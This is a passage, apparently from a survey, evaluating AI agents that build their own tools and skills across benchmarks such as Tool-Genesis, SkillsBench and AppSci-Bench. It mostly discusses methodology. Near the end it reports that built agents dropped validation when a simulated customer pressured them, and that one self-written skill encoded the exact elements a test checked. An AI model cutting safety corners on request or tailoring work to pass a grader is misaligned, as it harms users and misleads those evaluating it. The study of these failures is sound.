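The instructions can greatly lower a weak model's score. GPT-5-Nano solved 22 of the 50 tasks (44%) with mini-SWE-agent but only seven (14%) with Live-SWE-agent, a drop of 30 percentage points. The same change to the harness raised another model's score by 14 points. Because the effect depends on the model, no single figure can show how much tool-making adds to a score.

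With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Live-SWE-agent solved three more tasks than mini-SWE-agent on a 50-task sample from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. With the same model, it scored 45.8% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 43.6% for SWE-agent. The SWE-bench Pro result is impressive because SWE-agent has almost 7,000 lines of code and predefined tools for viewing and editing files. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the self-made tools, because the two harnesses differ in many other ways.

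Xia and colleagues also compared Live-SWE-agent with the agents that rewrite their own programs. On the 60 tasks from the Huxley-Gödel comparison, it solved 39, five more than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, without a long and expensive search beforehand. Much of this lead may come from Live-SWE-agent's starting agent, mini-SWE-agent, which on its own solved 59.8% of the full benchmark with GPT-5-Mini. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's starting agent solved only 40% of the 60 tasks with the same model.

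### Yunjue Agent against a Python interpreter

Li and colleagues compared Yunjue Agent with a simpler agent that could run Python code but kept no tools from one question to the next. Both used GPT-5 on the same 200 questions:

| Measure | Yunjue Agent, four batch sizes | Python interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.5% to 51.5% | 40.0% |
| Successful tool calls | 99.1% to 99.9% | 81.8% |
| Average tokens per tool call | 108 to 188 | 518 |
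| Cost per question | $0.59 to $0.74 | $0.71 |

Yunjue Agent answered 15 to 23 more questions at about the same cost, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain. Li and colleagues suggest that stored tools keep the context cleaner. An agent with only an interpreter has to write the whole program again each time it reads a web page, and about one call in five fails. The code and error messages stay in the context and may distract the model. An agent with a working page reader only has to write the tool's name and the page's address.

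The interpreter is a weak control for the tool library, however, because Yunjue Agent also divides the work among several agents and its prompts recommend particular tools. Li and colleagues treat the interpreter as the limiting case in which all the questions are in one infinitely large batch, but in a real batch each run would still make tools for its own question, even if the other runs couldn't use them. The gain may therefore come from making tools at all, from the extra agents, or from keeping tools for later. Researchers could measure the benefit of keeping tools by running Yunjue Agent with its library emptied after each question.

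The test with frozen libraries is stronger evidence that stored tools help, because Li and colleagues switched off further tool-making and the versions differed mainly in their tools. But it doesn't show that the agent had to make the tools itself. The most common ones search the web, read pages and do calculations, all of which developers could have supplied in advance.

This may also be why the gains vary so much between benchmarks. With Gemini 3 Pro, Yunjue Agent scored 16.9 points higher than the model alone on DeepSearchQA and 15.1 higher on FinSearchComp, two tests that require a lot of searching. On Humanity's Last Exam, which depends more on expert knowledge, it scored only 2.2 points higher. The model alone also had web search and a Python interpreter, but most of the comparison scores came from other publications, so its harness and budget may have differed.

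### Were the tools reused, or did the agent just try more often?

The strongest evidence against tool libraries comes from mathematics. LEGO-Prover, a 2023 system, converts ordinary proofs into a formal language so that the program Isabelle can check them. It also proves smaller results, called lemmas, and stores them for later problems. For example, it might prove once that the square of a real number is never negative, then use that fact in several proofs.

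Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined LEGO-Prover's published logs to see whether it reused the lemmas it created. It had created more than 20,000. Only 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts for successful proofs, and only one appeared word for word in more than one solution. The system may have changed some lemmas before using them, so the researchers also searched for lemma names. That raised the count to six, none of which appeared in more than two solutions.

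They then stopped the system from sharing lemmas between problems. In a test on 12 problems with GPT-4o-mini, it solved only one fewer. This test is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and a library has less chance to help with so few problems. The logs are more persuasive, because a lemma the system never reuses can't save it any work.

If the library wasn't responsible for LEGO-Prover's higher scores, something else must have been. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, considered computation. LEGO-Prover's developers had compared it with a simpler system, Draft-Sketch-Prove, by giving both the same number of attempts at each problem. But LEGO-Prover works on its library at the same time, so one attempt costs about six times as much with GPT-4o and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The researchers repeated the comparison on miniF2F, a set of competition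 problems, and then reduced LEGO-Prover's attempts until the costs matched:

| Model | Problems used | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Full test set | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 20% of the test set | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 10% of the test set | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover appeared to be six to eight points ahead when both systems had the same number of attempts. That advantage disappeared at equal cost, which for GPT-4o meant cutting LEGO-Prover from 50 attempts per problem to nine.

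A library might need more time to become useful, so a test with a small budget could understate LEGO-Prover's performance. The researchers therefore also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove extra attempts until its cost roughly matched that of LEGO-Prover's full run. Draft-Sketch-Prove still did about as well or better with GPT-4o, and clearly better with GPT-4o-mini. They couldn't afford the full comparison with o3-mini.

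They also checked whether LEGO-Prover had used old lemmas as examples to adapt, as its developers had suggested. Lemmas from the library resembled parts of individual proofs, but they were no more likely than other lemmas to resemble parts of two different proofs. The system seems to have written lemmas that each suited only one problem.

TroVE, which stores Python functions, had similar results. In the 2024 study, its final libraries contained 15 functions after 3,201 mathematics questions, but it reused only two of them in correct solutions, three times in total. One tests whether a number is prime and the other whether it is a perfect square, so a model could easily write either again. Without its library but with the same number of attempts, TroVE did significantly better in two of the four subjects tested.

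Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TROVE on MATH*, found that the original comparison had also been unequal. TroVE generates 15 programs for each question: five that make a function, five that use a stored one and five that do neither. The simpler method, plain sampling, only writes ordinary programs, and the published score for it seems to have come from far fewer than 15. These are the results when both methods generate 15:

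| Method | Original study | Re-evaluation with 15 programs each |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 12% | 24% |
| TroVE | 20% | 22% |
| TroVE with a corrected vote | Not tested | 25% |

Plain sampling doubled its score and slightly outperformed TroVE as originally programmed. Sesterhenn and colleagues then found a fault in how TroVE chose its final answer. It was supposed to choose the most common answer among all 15 programs, but it first held a separate vote within each group of five. Suppose two programs in each group give the correct answer, 12, while the other three agree on a wrong answer, which is 10 in one group, 15 in another and 20 in the third. The correct answer has six votes overall and each wrong answer has three, but 12 loses the vote in every group, so it never reaches the final round.

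Correcting the vote raised TroVE's score to 25%, one point above plain sampling, but the difference was not significant. TroVE's three kinds of prompt produced more varied answers, and each solved some questions that the other two missed. This variety could give the harness a small advantage even if the model never reuses a function, since different instructions may lead it to different approaches. But when Sesterhenn and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of the 15 programs was correct, TroVE led by only 44% to 43%.

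The same problem may affect results on GAIA. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) discuss DynaSaur, an agent whose developers reported a leading GAIA score even though it seldom reused its own functions. The developers gave every system 20 steps, but a step can use more computation in one system than in another. Extra computation could explain DynaSaur's score, though Berlot-Attwell and colleagues didn't rerun the agent to check.

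### Do these findings apply to newer agents?

One objection to the mathematics studies is that their models were weak. TroVE ran on CodeLlama 7B, a small model from 2023 that may have been unable to write general functions or recognize when to use them. GPT-4o and o3-mini are stronger but still well behind the models of late 2026. Xia and colleagues argue that better models benefit more from making tools, and their 50-task test supports this. Their 500-task test is less clear, because Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score but gained the same 3.2 points as GPT-5-Mini. Models may need a certain level of ability to make useful tools, but the benefit doesn't seem to grow steadily beyond that level.

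Research on harnesses in general is also mixed on whether stronger models benefit less from them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the harness, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. At Level 2, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a ten-model study in which more capable models gained less from the harness on bug fixes but more on programming tasks that were more open-ended. As models improve, self-written tools may therefore become unnecessary for some tasks and more valuable for others.

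Mathematics may also be a poor test of reuse, as Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper. The questions they studied were varied, and standard Python libraries already contained most of what the questions had in common. Office work is more repetitive. An agent that reviews a hundred contracts needs to extract text a hundred times, and a standard library may not handle the company's mix of scans and old file formats.

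Newer agents do reuse tools in this kind of work. Mak and colleagues' agents used "extract_text.py" in about a quarter of their runs on APEX-Agents. Yunjue Agent needed only 97 tools for the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, so it doesn't have LEGO-Prover's problem of storing thousands of results it never uses again. But frequent use doesn't prove that a tool raises the score, since an agent may use a script it could have rewritten in seconds.

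The lack of reuse matters less for Live-SWE-agent because it isn't meant to keep tools for later tasks. An editing tool can be worth making for a single bug fix if the agent uses it several times. The studies of LEGO-Prover and TroVE are therefore evidence against those libraries, but they provide little evidence about temporary tools. For both libraries and temporary tools, it matters whether the gain remains when costs are equal. Yunjue Agent cost about the same as the interpreter, and Live-SWE-agent cost slightly less than mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5, so the advantage of newer systems can't be entirely due to extra computation.

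### An experiment to separate the four explanations

Researchers could separate the explanations by running several versions of one agent on the same tasks, with the same budget:

| Version | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| Plain | Uses a command line. The harness deletes its files after each task. |
| Review | As in Plain, but a reminder after each command tells it to review its work. The reminder doesn't mention tools. |
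| Temporary tools | As in Review, but the reminder also suggests making tools. The harness still deletes them after each task. |
| Kept tools | As in Temporary tools, but the agent keeps its tools for later tasks. |
| Supplied tools | As in Review, but the agent starts with tools that developers wrote for similar tasks. It can't save new ones. |

Comparing Plain with Review shows how much the reminder, which is part of the harness, contributes. Comparing Review with Temporary tools shows whether making tools helps within a task, and comparing Temporary tools with Kept tools shows whether a library adds anything. If Supplied tools does as well as Kept tools, the agent benefits from having the tools but doesn't need to make them itself.

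Running every version with at least two models would show how much depends on the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, separates differences in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, the interaction between them and chance variation between runs. A simple way to write this is:

score = average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + chance

The interaction is large when a harness helps one model and harms another. In Xia and colleagues' 50-task test, the new instructions added 14 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and subtracted 30 with GPT-5-Nano, an interaction of 14 − (−30) = 44 points. Testing only one of these models would have led to a misleading conclusion about tool-making.

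To measure the effect of computation, researchers could run the plain version at several budgets. The budget should cover everything the agent does, including writing tools that fail and merging old ones. *MedicalHarness* already counts extra model calls, such as those that summarize a conversation, toward each run's budget. If the plain agent finishes early, it could use the rest of its budget for more attempts and choose its most common answer. It must not use the correct answers to choose, or the comparison would have the same problem as pass@3.

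The order of the tasks matters too, because an agent can only reuse a tool after making it. Researchers should therefore run the version that keeps its tools several times, with the tasks in different orders. They should also publish the result for each task and a record of every tool call. Starace's study is a good model for much of this, because its predictions were set out in advance, its questions were kept the same and each question was attempted three times.

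GAIA's 165 public questions would not be enough. Suppose two versions have different results on 20% of the tasks, and one is truly five points better. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, with one run of each version, the number of tasks n must be about:

n = (2.8 / 0.05)² × (0.20 − 0.05²) ≈ 620

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. With 165 questions, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more, twice the gain that Live-SWE-agent achieved with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, so it would be large enough.

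Testing five versions with two models, three times each on 620 tasks, would take 18,600 attempts. At $0.68 per attempt, the average for Live-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the experiment would cost about $12,600, less than a single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. With longer tasks like those on which Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 per attempt, it would cost almost $500,000.

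## How can the tools themselves be tested?

An experiment like that could show whether self-made tools raise an agent's score, but not whether the tools are correct. An agent may answer correctly despite a broken PDF reader because it found the same text on a web page, or incorrectly despite a good one because it opened the wrong file. To test the tool itself, researchers have to run it on inputs whose correct results they know, preferably ones the agent didn't see when it wrote the tool.

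Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran 222 tools that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written for tasks such as decoding an unusual binary file format on 10 to 22 hidden inputs each. Only seven of the tools gave any correct results, although the others often ran without crashing. Tools written by people passed every test. The agents had still passed 31% to 34% of their tasks while building the faulty tools.

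That pass rate barely reflects the quality of the tools, because an agent that couldn't make any tools also passed 34%. In a separate trial with Claude Sonnet, one session scored 95% even though its file decoder failed on every hidden input. The hidden tests may be somewhat unfair, since they cover the whole file format and the agent may have seen only part of it. But Haiku wrote a tool for checking records that passed every hidden test in all three repeats, so it could sometimes get a whole format right.

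### What Tool-Genesis measures

In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) test tools on a larger scale and at several stages. They collected MCP servers from public sources and kept 86 that worked reliably, which together contain 508 tools. They added 2,150 tasks and 9,441 unit tests. Each unit test calls one tool with particular arguments and compares the output with the expected output.

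The model receives only a description of what users need. It has to decide which tools to make and which arguments they take, then write the code. For example, one of the original servers finds rentals on Airbnb with two tools. The search tool requires a location and also accepts dates, prices and the number of guests. The other tool gives the details of one listing. A model working only from the description might make one tool instead of two, or as many as five.

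The benchmark then checks the new server at four levels:

1. The researchers start the server three times and see whether it responds. They also check that it lists its tools in the required format.
2. They compare the names and arguments of its tools with those of the original server, which serves as the reference.
3. They run the unit tests. The ordinary ones use normal inputs, and the strict ones add boundary cases and invalid inputs, such as a search without a location.
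4. They give the tools to a second agent, which runs on Qwen3-14B, and a language model grades its work on the tasks. The second agent is the same for every server, so a strong model can't make up for its own bad tools by using them cleverly.

To compare interfaces, a program pairs each new tool with the most similar reference tool and counts the pairs that are similar enough. The score is:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

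P is the share of the new tools that match a reference tool, and R is the share of the reference tools that have a match. If a model makes three tools for the Airbnb server and two of them match, P is 2/3, R is 1 and the score is 0.8. If it makes one tool that both searches and shows details, P is at most 1 and R is at most 1/2, so the score can't exceed 0.67 even if the tool works perfectly. *Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation in End-to-End CLI Tool Scenarios* (2026) similarly criticizes unit tests that require particular function names, because they force every program into the same design. It instead treats command-line programs as black boxes, without prescribing how the code is organized.

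The unit tests have a different weakness, which is that they can give a wrong answer a high score. According to the paper's appendix, half of the score depends on whether the output has the same fields as the expected one, and the other half on how similar the two texts are. Suppose a listing costs $120 and the tool returns $210 in the right format. It gets full marks for the fields and probably most of the marks for similarity. Many of the expected outputs also come from recorded calls to the reference tools, so if a reference tool made a mistake, the expected output is wrong too.

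### A repair loop gets servers running but leaves many faults

Xia, Hu and colleagues ran each model in two ways. In a single pass, it wrote the interface and the code without running anything. With a repair loop, it could run its code in a sandbox, read the errors and make changes for up to ten steps. These are the results for four of the models, with 1 as the highest possible score on the first four measures:

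| Model | Method | Servers that ran | Interface match | Ordinary tests | Strict tests | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Single pass | 0.759 | 0.688 | 0.281 | 0.161 | 0.372 |
| GPT-5.1 | Repair loop | 0.941 | 0.867 | 0.421 | 0.246 | 0.604 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Single pass | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.084 | 0.037 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Repair loop | 0.977 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.255 | 0.581 |
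| Kimi K2 | Single pass | 0.372 | 0.342 | 0.144 | 0.087 | 0.215 |
| Kimi K2 | Repair loop | 0.976 | 0.898 | 0.389 | 0.235 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4.1 | Single pass | 0.738 | 0.675 | 0.261 | 0.129 | 0.330 |
| GPT-4.1 | Repair loop | 0.756 | 0.691 | 0.288 | 0.145 | 0.433 |

The numbers above come from the paper's results table and are labeled as the latest in its caption. Some numbers in the paper's discussion differ, including a strict test score of 0.726 for Gemini 3 Flash with the repair loop.

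In Xia, Hu and colleagues' results, many of the servers never started, and a server that doesn't start appears to score zero on everything else. This seems to explain the low interface scores better than their conclusion that even the best models struggle to design precise interfaces in a single pass. If we divide GPT-5.1's interface score by its share of running servers, we get 0.688/0.759 = 0.91 in a single pass and 0.867/0.941 = 0.92 with the repair loop, so its interfaces were mostly close to the reference when the server ran.

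The same calculation is less encouraging for the code. Gemini 3 Flash's strict test score, divided by its share of running servers, is 0.26 both in a single pass and with the repair loop. For GPT-5.1, the ratio rises only from 0.21 to 0.26 with the loop. The repair loop mostly got more servers to start, and didn't make the running ones much more correct. The ratio may understate the loop's benefit, because the servers it repaired were probably harder to write. But the result fits the pattern in earlier sections that agents repair crashes more easily than silent faults.

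Later models would probably do better, since all of these date from 2025. Training Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 500 successful examples of tool-making raised its task success with the repair loop from 0.336 to 0.399.

### How small errors multiply

Even a small error rate matters if a task has many steps. Suppose an agent that reviews contracts extracts the text, finds the termination clause and calculates the date. If each step is right 95% of the time, and a mistake at any step ruins the answer, the chance of a correct answer is 0.95³, or about 86%. The formula is the one for succeeding on every attempt, with steps in place of attempts:

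| Success at each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 82% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 36% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 12% |

The tasks in Tool-Genesis take six steps on average. To complete 90% of six-step tasks, an agent would need to get each step right 98.3% of the time.

The success rate of a single step is also the product of the success rates of its parts. If a tool accepts the right arguments 98% of the time, its code handles the file correctly 98% of the time and the agent calls it properly 99% of the time, the step succeeds 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 95% of the time. Each part looks reliable by itself, but the agent would fail nearly two-thirds of 20-step tasks.

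The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, but neither assumption is quite true. A text extractor that can't read scans will fail on every scanned page and perhaps on no others, so its errors will be concentrated in a few contracts. An agent may also notice that the extracted text for a page is blank and try another tool.

### Why task success can be higher than the test score

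GPT-5.1's results seem to contradict this arithmetic. Tasks in Tool-Genesis use three different tools on average. If GPT-5.1's strict test score of 0.246 were the chance that a tool works, all three would work only 1.5% of the time (0.246³), but its task success was 0.604.

This is partly because the strict tests include inputs that rarely come up in the tasks. A search tool that crashes when the location is missing will still help an agent that always supplies one. The second agent can also try a different tool or ignore a bad result. A language model grades its answers and may accept a plausible one that is wrong. And if the tests call a tool by its reference name, a working tool with another name could fail them.

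The two numbers also measure different things, because task success is relative to the reference tools. If the second agent solved 50% of the tasks with the reference tools and 30% with GPT-5.1's, GPT-5.1 would score about 0.6. A score of 0.604 therefore doesn't mean the agent completed 60% of the tasks.

The exact calculation is unclear because the printed formula must contain a mistake. It is:

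task success = (1 − score with the reference tools) / (1 − score with the new tools)

This formula gives 1 if the agent fails completely with both sets of tools, and 0 if it succeeds completely with the reference tools but only partly with the new ones. Until someone corrects it, the task success column is more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often their tools will work.

### TM-Bench uses existing research code

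*LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can turn published research code into a tool. In each of 15 tasks, most of them medical, the agent gets a one-sentence description, a link to the code and an example of the arguments. It must install the software and write a function that uses it. The researchers then call the function with two or three new inputs per task and run unit tests on the results, 124 in total. The tests check the values, the format and any files the tool should produce. A tool counts as correct only if it passes all of its tests.

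ToolMaker, the researchers' own system, made 12 correct tools with GPT-4o, while OpenHands, a general coding agent, made three with the same model. ToolMaker cost more per tool, $0.94 compared with $0.15, so extra computation could explain some of its advantage. Seven of OpenHands' attempts failed because the software didn't install.

One of ToolMaker's failures shows why the hidden inputs should differ from the example. Its tool for predicting which parts of a protein touch each other worked on two of the three hidden inputs but failed on the third, which contained a placeholder for an unknown part of the protein. The example had no placeholder. When the researchers added one to the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed every test. Similarly, if an agent at work builds a tool from a first contract that has no footnotes, the tool can fail on later contracts that do.

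TM-Bench is strict about correctness, but it has only 15 tasks, so the margin of error on ToolMaker's 80% score is about 20 points. The researchers also chose only code that they could install themselves. They fixed the version of each project, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a tool still works after someone updates the code it depends on.

### SciEvo judges tools by answers and use

SciEvo contains a library of 925 tools and 1,590 science questions that require calculations. To build the library, Lu, Kong and colleagues (*Beyond Static Tools*, 2026) had an agent answer questions with known answers, and kept a tool only if it had helped produce a correct answer. This filter removes tools that are useless or obviously wrong, but a function that works only in grams will pass if the question it was created for uses grams.

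The benchmark measures accuracy and how often the agent uses each tool:

TRR@k = tools used at least k times / all tools

The researchers call this the tool reuse rate. Their system reached 0.99 at k = 1, which they take to mean that the agent successfully reused almost every tool. But a tool counts at k = 1 after a single use, and an agent normally writes a tool because it is about to use it. The rate of 0.41 at k = 10 is better evidence that many of the tools were useful for more than one question. On SciEval, an older set of science questions, the rates were only 0.48 at k = 1 and 0.05 at k = 10.

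With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the system answered 62% of the SciEvo questions correctly, compared with 36% when the model wrote an ordinary program for each one. These scores suggest that the system as a whole helps, but they don't show which tools are wrong.

A language model could look for faulty tools by reading their code, but this is unreliable. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* therefore instructs its grader not to work out the code's results by reading it. The grader instead judges qualities such as whether another model could call the tool correctly from its description alone. This can catch a confusing argument name, but it can miss a wrong formula.

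### When models build and test whole agents

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tests whether a model can build a complete agent. It has seven tasks, such as checking invoices and reviewing contracts for violations of company policy. The model can question a simulated customer, explore the customer's systems and write its own tests. The researchers then try the finished agent on hidden cases.

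Each model builds three agents for each task, and its score on each hidden case is the lowest of the three agents' scores. If the agents score 1, 1 and 0 on an invoice, the model gets 0 instead of the average, 0.67. If one of the agents doesn't work at all, the model gets 0 for the whole task. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 59.1% in Claude Code. In the researchers' own harness, with instructions to keep testing and improving the agent, it scored 44.7% by this measure and 58.3% by the average.

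The builders' own tests were usually too easy. In 86 of 132 builds (65%), the agent scored 99% or more on the builder's tests, often before the builder had made any improvements. A typical set had only seven or eight cases. Claude Opus 4.8's agents gained an average of 16.9 points on the builder's tests but only 3.2 on the hidden ones. Any system that lets a model decide whether to keep a tool it wrote may have the same problem.

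A total score can hide a serious fault in an agent, as it did with one built to review contracts. The builder divided the work between two agents, and the one that wrote the code never received the name of the field that contained the document. The finished agent therefore never received the contracts, but it still scored 0.37. A similar agent with better instructions for reading the file scored 0.50. A unit test that checked whether the agent could read a contract would have found the fault immediately.

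*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) also has models build agents, here for customer service, and takes the cost of running them into account. An agent whose conversations cost 10% more than the budget on average loses ten percentage points. The agents Claude Opus 5 built passed 23.9% of the hidden conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents designed by experts. The models could again write their own tests, but these tests repeated the models' misunderstandings of what the customer wanted.

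### What the benchmarks leave out

| Benchmark | What the model makes | What counts as success | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Genesis | A server with several tools | The server runs, matches the reference, passes tests and helps a second agent | Cost, security and later changes |
| TM-Bench | One tool based on research code | The tool passes every hidden test | Security and updates to the research code |
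| SciEvo | A library of scientific functions | Correct answers and frequently used tools | Hidden tests of each tool, cost and security |
| AppSci-Bench | A whole agent | Good results on hidden cases from all three builds | Tests of each tool, running cost and later changes |
| τ^τ-Bench | A customer-service agent | Correct handling of hidden conversations within a budget | Tests of each tool and security flaws in the code |

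A tool could do well on all of these benchmarks and still have a security flaw, such as sending every contract to an outside server. *AppSci-Bench* does include some safety tests, in which the simulated customer pressures the agent to cut corners. When the customer asked the agents to drop validation, they complied in every case the researchers could score.

Maintenance gets the least attention, although some τ^τ-Bench tasks start with a faulty agent that the builder has to repair. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy test maintenance more directly by returning to an earlier kind of task after the agent has changed its library, which programmers call a regression test. Such tests would be useful for Yunjue Agent, which merges similar tools and stores the result without running it. If the system kept the tests for both original tools and ran them on the merged one, this could reveal, for example, that a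 merged PDF reader drops footnotes, if at least one test file has a footnote.

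## Do self-written skills help on later tasks?

A tool can pass every test and still not help with the agent's next task. Most experiments on this question study skills, which combine written instructions with scripts, and the results depend largely on what the agent knew when it wrote the skill. Skills that agents write before attempting a task have mostly failed to help, but those they revise after a program has checked their work have sometimes matched skills written by people.

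### Why a learning agent has no single score

An ordinary agent starts every task in the same state, so researchers can run the tasks in any order and average the results. An agent that saves skills starts each task with whatever it has stored, which depends on the tasks it has done, their order, and chance. The same agent can therefore score differently on the same set of tasks. Suppose an agent reviews 50 contracts, some of them scanned. If a scanned contract comes first, the agent may write a script that recognizes text in images and use it for all 50. If the first ten are ordinary PDFs, it may save a simpler script and keep using it when the scans arrive, losing pages without noticing.

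Averaging over repeated runs doesn't solve the problem by itself. As Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, point out, repeated runs of a task aren't independent if the second run can read what the agent saved during the first. A sound test would work like this:

1. Divide the tasks into a building set and a test set, for example contracts from different clients.
2. Let the agent work through the building set and save skills.
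3. Freeze the library, and start every test task from the same copy.
4. Empty the library and repeat the whole process several times, with the building tasks in different orders.
5. Run an agent that stores nothing on the same test tasks, with the same model, harness and budget.

The fourth step is expensive, but without it one lucky library can decide the result. Suppose three libraries, built in different orders, change the test score by +9, +2 and −2 points. The average gain is 3 points and the standard deviation is 5.6, so the standard error is 5.6/√3 = 3.2 points. This is almost no evidence that the skills help, but a researcher who built only the first library would have reported a gain of 9 points. Testing that library on more tasks wouldn't reveal the problem, because the gain varies from one library to another. Yunjue Agent's warm-start test, which carried a library over to new benchmarks,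 apparently used only one order.

The comparison agent must also store nothing, which takes care to ensure because agents such as Claude Code can keep notes and reload them in later sessions. Dong and colleagues therefore give each run a new session and working directory, don't let runs share history or caches, and never copy anything from a finished run into a later one.

### SkillsBench tests skills written before the first attempt

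*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measures how much skills help on 87 tasks in eight fields, such as finding flood risks in streamflow data or building pivot tables in Excel. A program checks each result. Every agent attempts each task three times without skills and three times with curated skills, which people wrote for a whole class of problems. These skills must not contain the task's answer, file names or specific numbers. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, they raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

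For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agents write their own skills. One session received the task's instructions and files, along with Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill that explains how to write skills. The prompt told the agent not to solve the task. A new session then attempted the task with the finished skills installed:

| Skills | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI |
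|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 46.8% | 36.0% |
| Self-written | 34.9% (−8.1 points) | 35.5% (−11.3) | 24.5% (−11.5) |
| Curated | 61.2% (+18.2) | 66.5% (+19.7) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

If we treat the 261 runs in each condition as independent, the margin of error on each difference is about eight points. Chance could just barely explain the loss for Opus 4.7 alone, but it is less likely to explain all three losses.

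Li and colleagues read some of the logs to find out what went wrong. With Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills in 10 of the 12 runs they examined. In Claude Code, writing and solving took place in the same sandbox during a single trial, and on one task the agent ran out of room to solve the problem because it was still writing the skill. When agents did use their skills, they sometimes trusted a mistake. One skill insisted that a 3D scan was measured in millimeters and multiplied by 1,000 accordingly, so the agent reported a mass that was wrong by three orders of magnitude. The human-written skill for this task warned against exactly that assumption. (Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimeter reading too.)

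The best result for a self-written skill came on a task about fixing a web page whose layout shifts. Claude Code passed every time with its own skill and never with the curated one. But it had written the skill in the sandbox used for grading, and the skill listed the faulty components and every page element that the test checked, so it would be little use on another web page.

These explanations don't fully account for the losses. A skill that the agent never opens can't mislead it, yet Codex and Gemini CLI lost the most. Missing runs explain very little of the loss. Gemini CLI had no valid result for 8 of its 261 runs with self-written skills, but counting them as failures would lower its pass rate by less than one point, and Codex was missing only three. The experiment is good evidence that this procedure for writing skills doesn't work, but weaker evidence that the skills themselves were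 harmful.

### Why the earlier result was milder

Jiang and colleagues record in their survey of skills that an earlier version of SkillsBench found an average loss of only 1.3 points with self-written skills and a gain of 16.2 with curated ones. The procedure has since changed, so the results don't show that newer models write worse skills. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *SkillEvolver* that the model in the earlier test wrote its skill in one call, from the task's instructions alone. The software that Li and colleagues used then could run only one continuous session per task, so they designed a new task format in which a skill could be written in one session and used in another.

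Separating the sessions makes the test more realistic, because an agent that loads a skill next month won't remember writing it. It also adds a way to fail, because the agent in the new session may not notice that the skill exists. Li and colleagues changed the models and the set of tasks too, so we can't tell from the two averages how much of the larger loss comes from any one change.

### Is SkillsBench a fair test of learning?

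Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, object that agents in SkillsBench write each skill for a single task that they already know, and use it immediately. The agents also never revise a skill after seeing it fail. This is a good objection. The losses are evidence against writing instructions before an agent has any experience, but they provide little evidence about skills that an agent improves over many tasks.

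*FinSkillBench*, a benchmark of investment work, has the same limitation but rules out one of the explanations for the losses. Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *FinSkillBench*, had agents write one to three skills at the start of a task, load them and then solve it. The agents loaded their skills in 97.7% of the runs, so overlooking them can't have been the problem. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was still almost unchanged:

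| Condition | Average score | Change from no skills | Median tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 0.366 | – | 19,952 |
| Self-written skills | 0.371 | +0.005 (−0.002 to +0.011) | 40,034 |
| Curated skills | 0.528 | +0.162 (+0.152 to +0.171) | 22,546 |

These figures combine results from eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 5,280 runs in each condition. They leave out a ninth, Phi-4, which scored zero throughout. With so many runs, a benefit of more than about one percentage point is unlikely, even though the agents used twice as many tokens.

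The curated skills had better instructions and also came with tested programs for jobs such as choosing the best mix of stocks. On the simplest version of that task, they raised the score from 0.247 to 0.719. They made no difference to extracting figures from company filings, which agents could already do with a tool available in every condition. Much of the value of a curated skill may therefore lie in its code. To match it, an agent has to write working code, which it has little chance to test if it writes the skill before attempting the task.

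### Writing skills before the task is known

Zhou and colleagues' own benchmark, SkillGenBench, comes closer to the protocol above. A model writes skills from a code repository or a set of long documents. Depending on the setting, it gets the task in advance or has to build a skill library before it gets any tasks. A separate agent running on MiniMax-2.5 then uses the skills to attempt each of 187 tasks up to three times. The model writing the skills never has access to the test cases, and as in Tool-Genesis, the same agent uses every model's skills.

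The researchers tried five methods of writing skills with six models each. MiniMax-2.5 solved 13.8% of the code tasks and 23.4% of the document tasks without skills. These are the averages with them:
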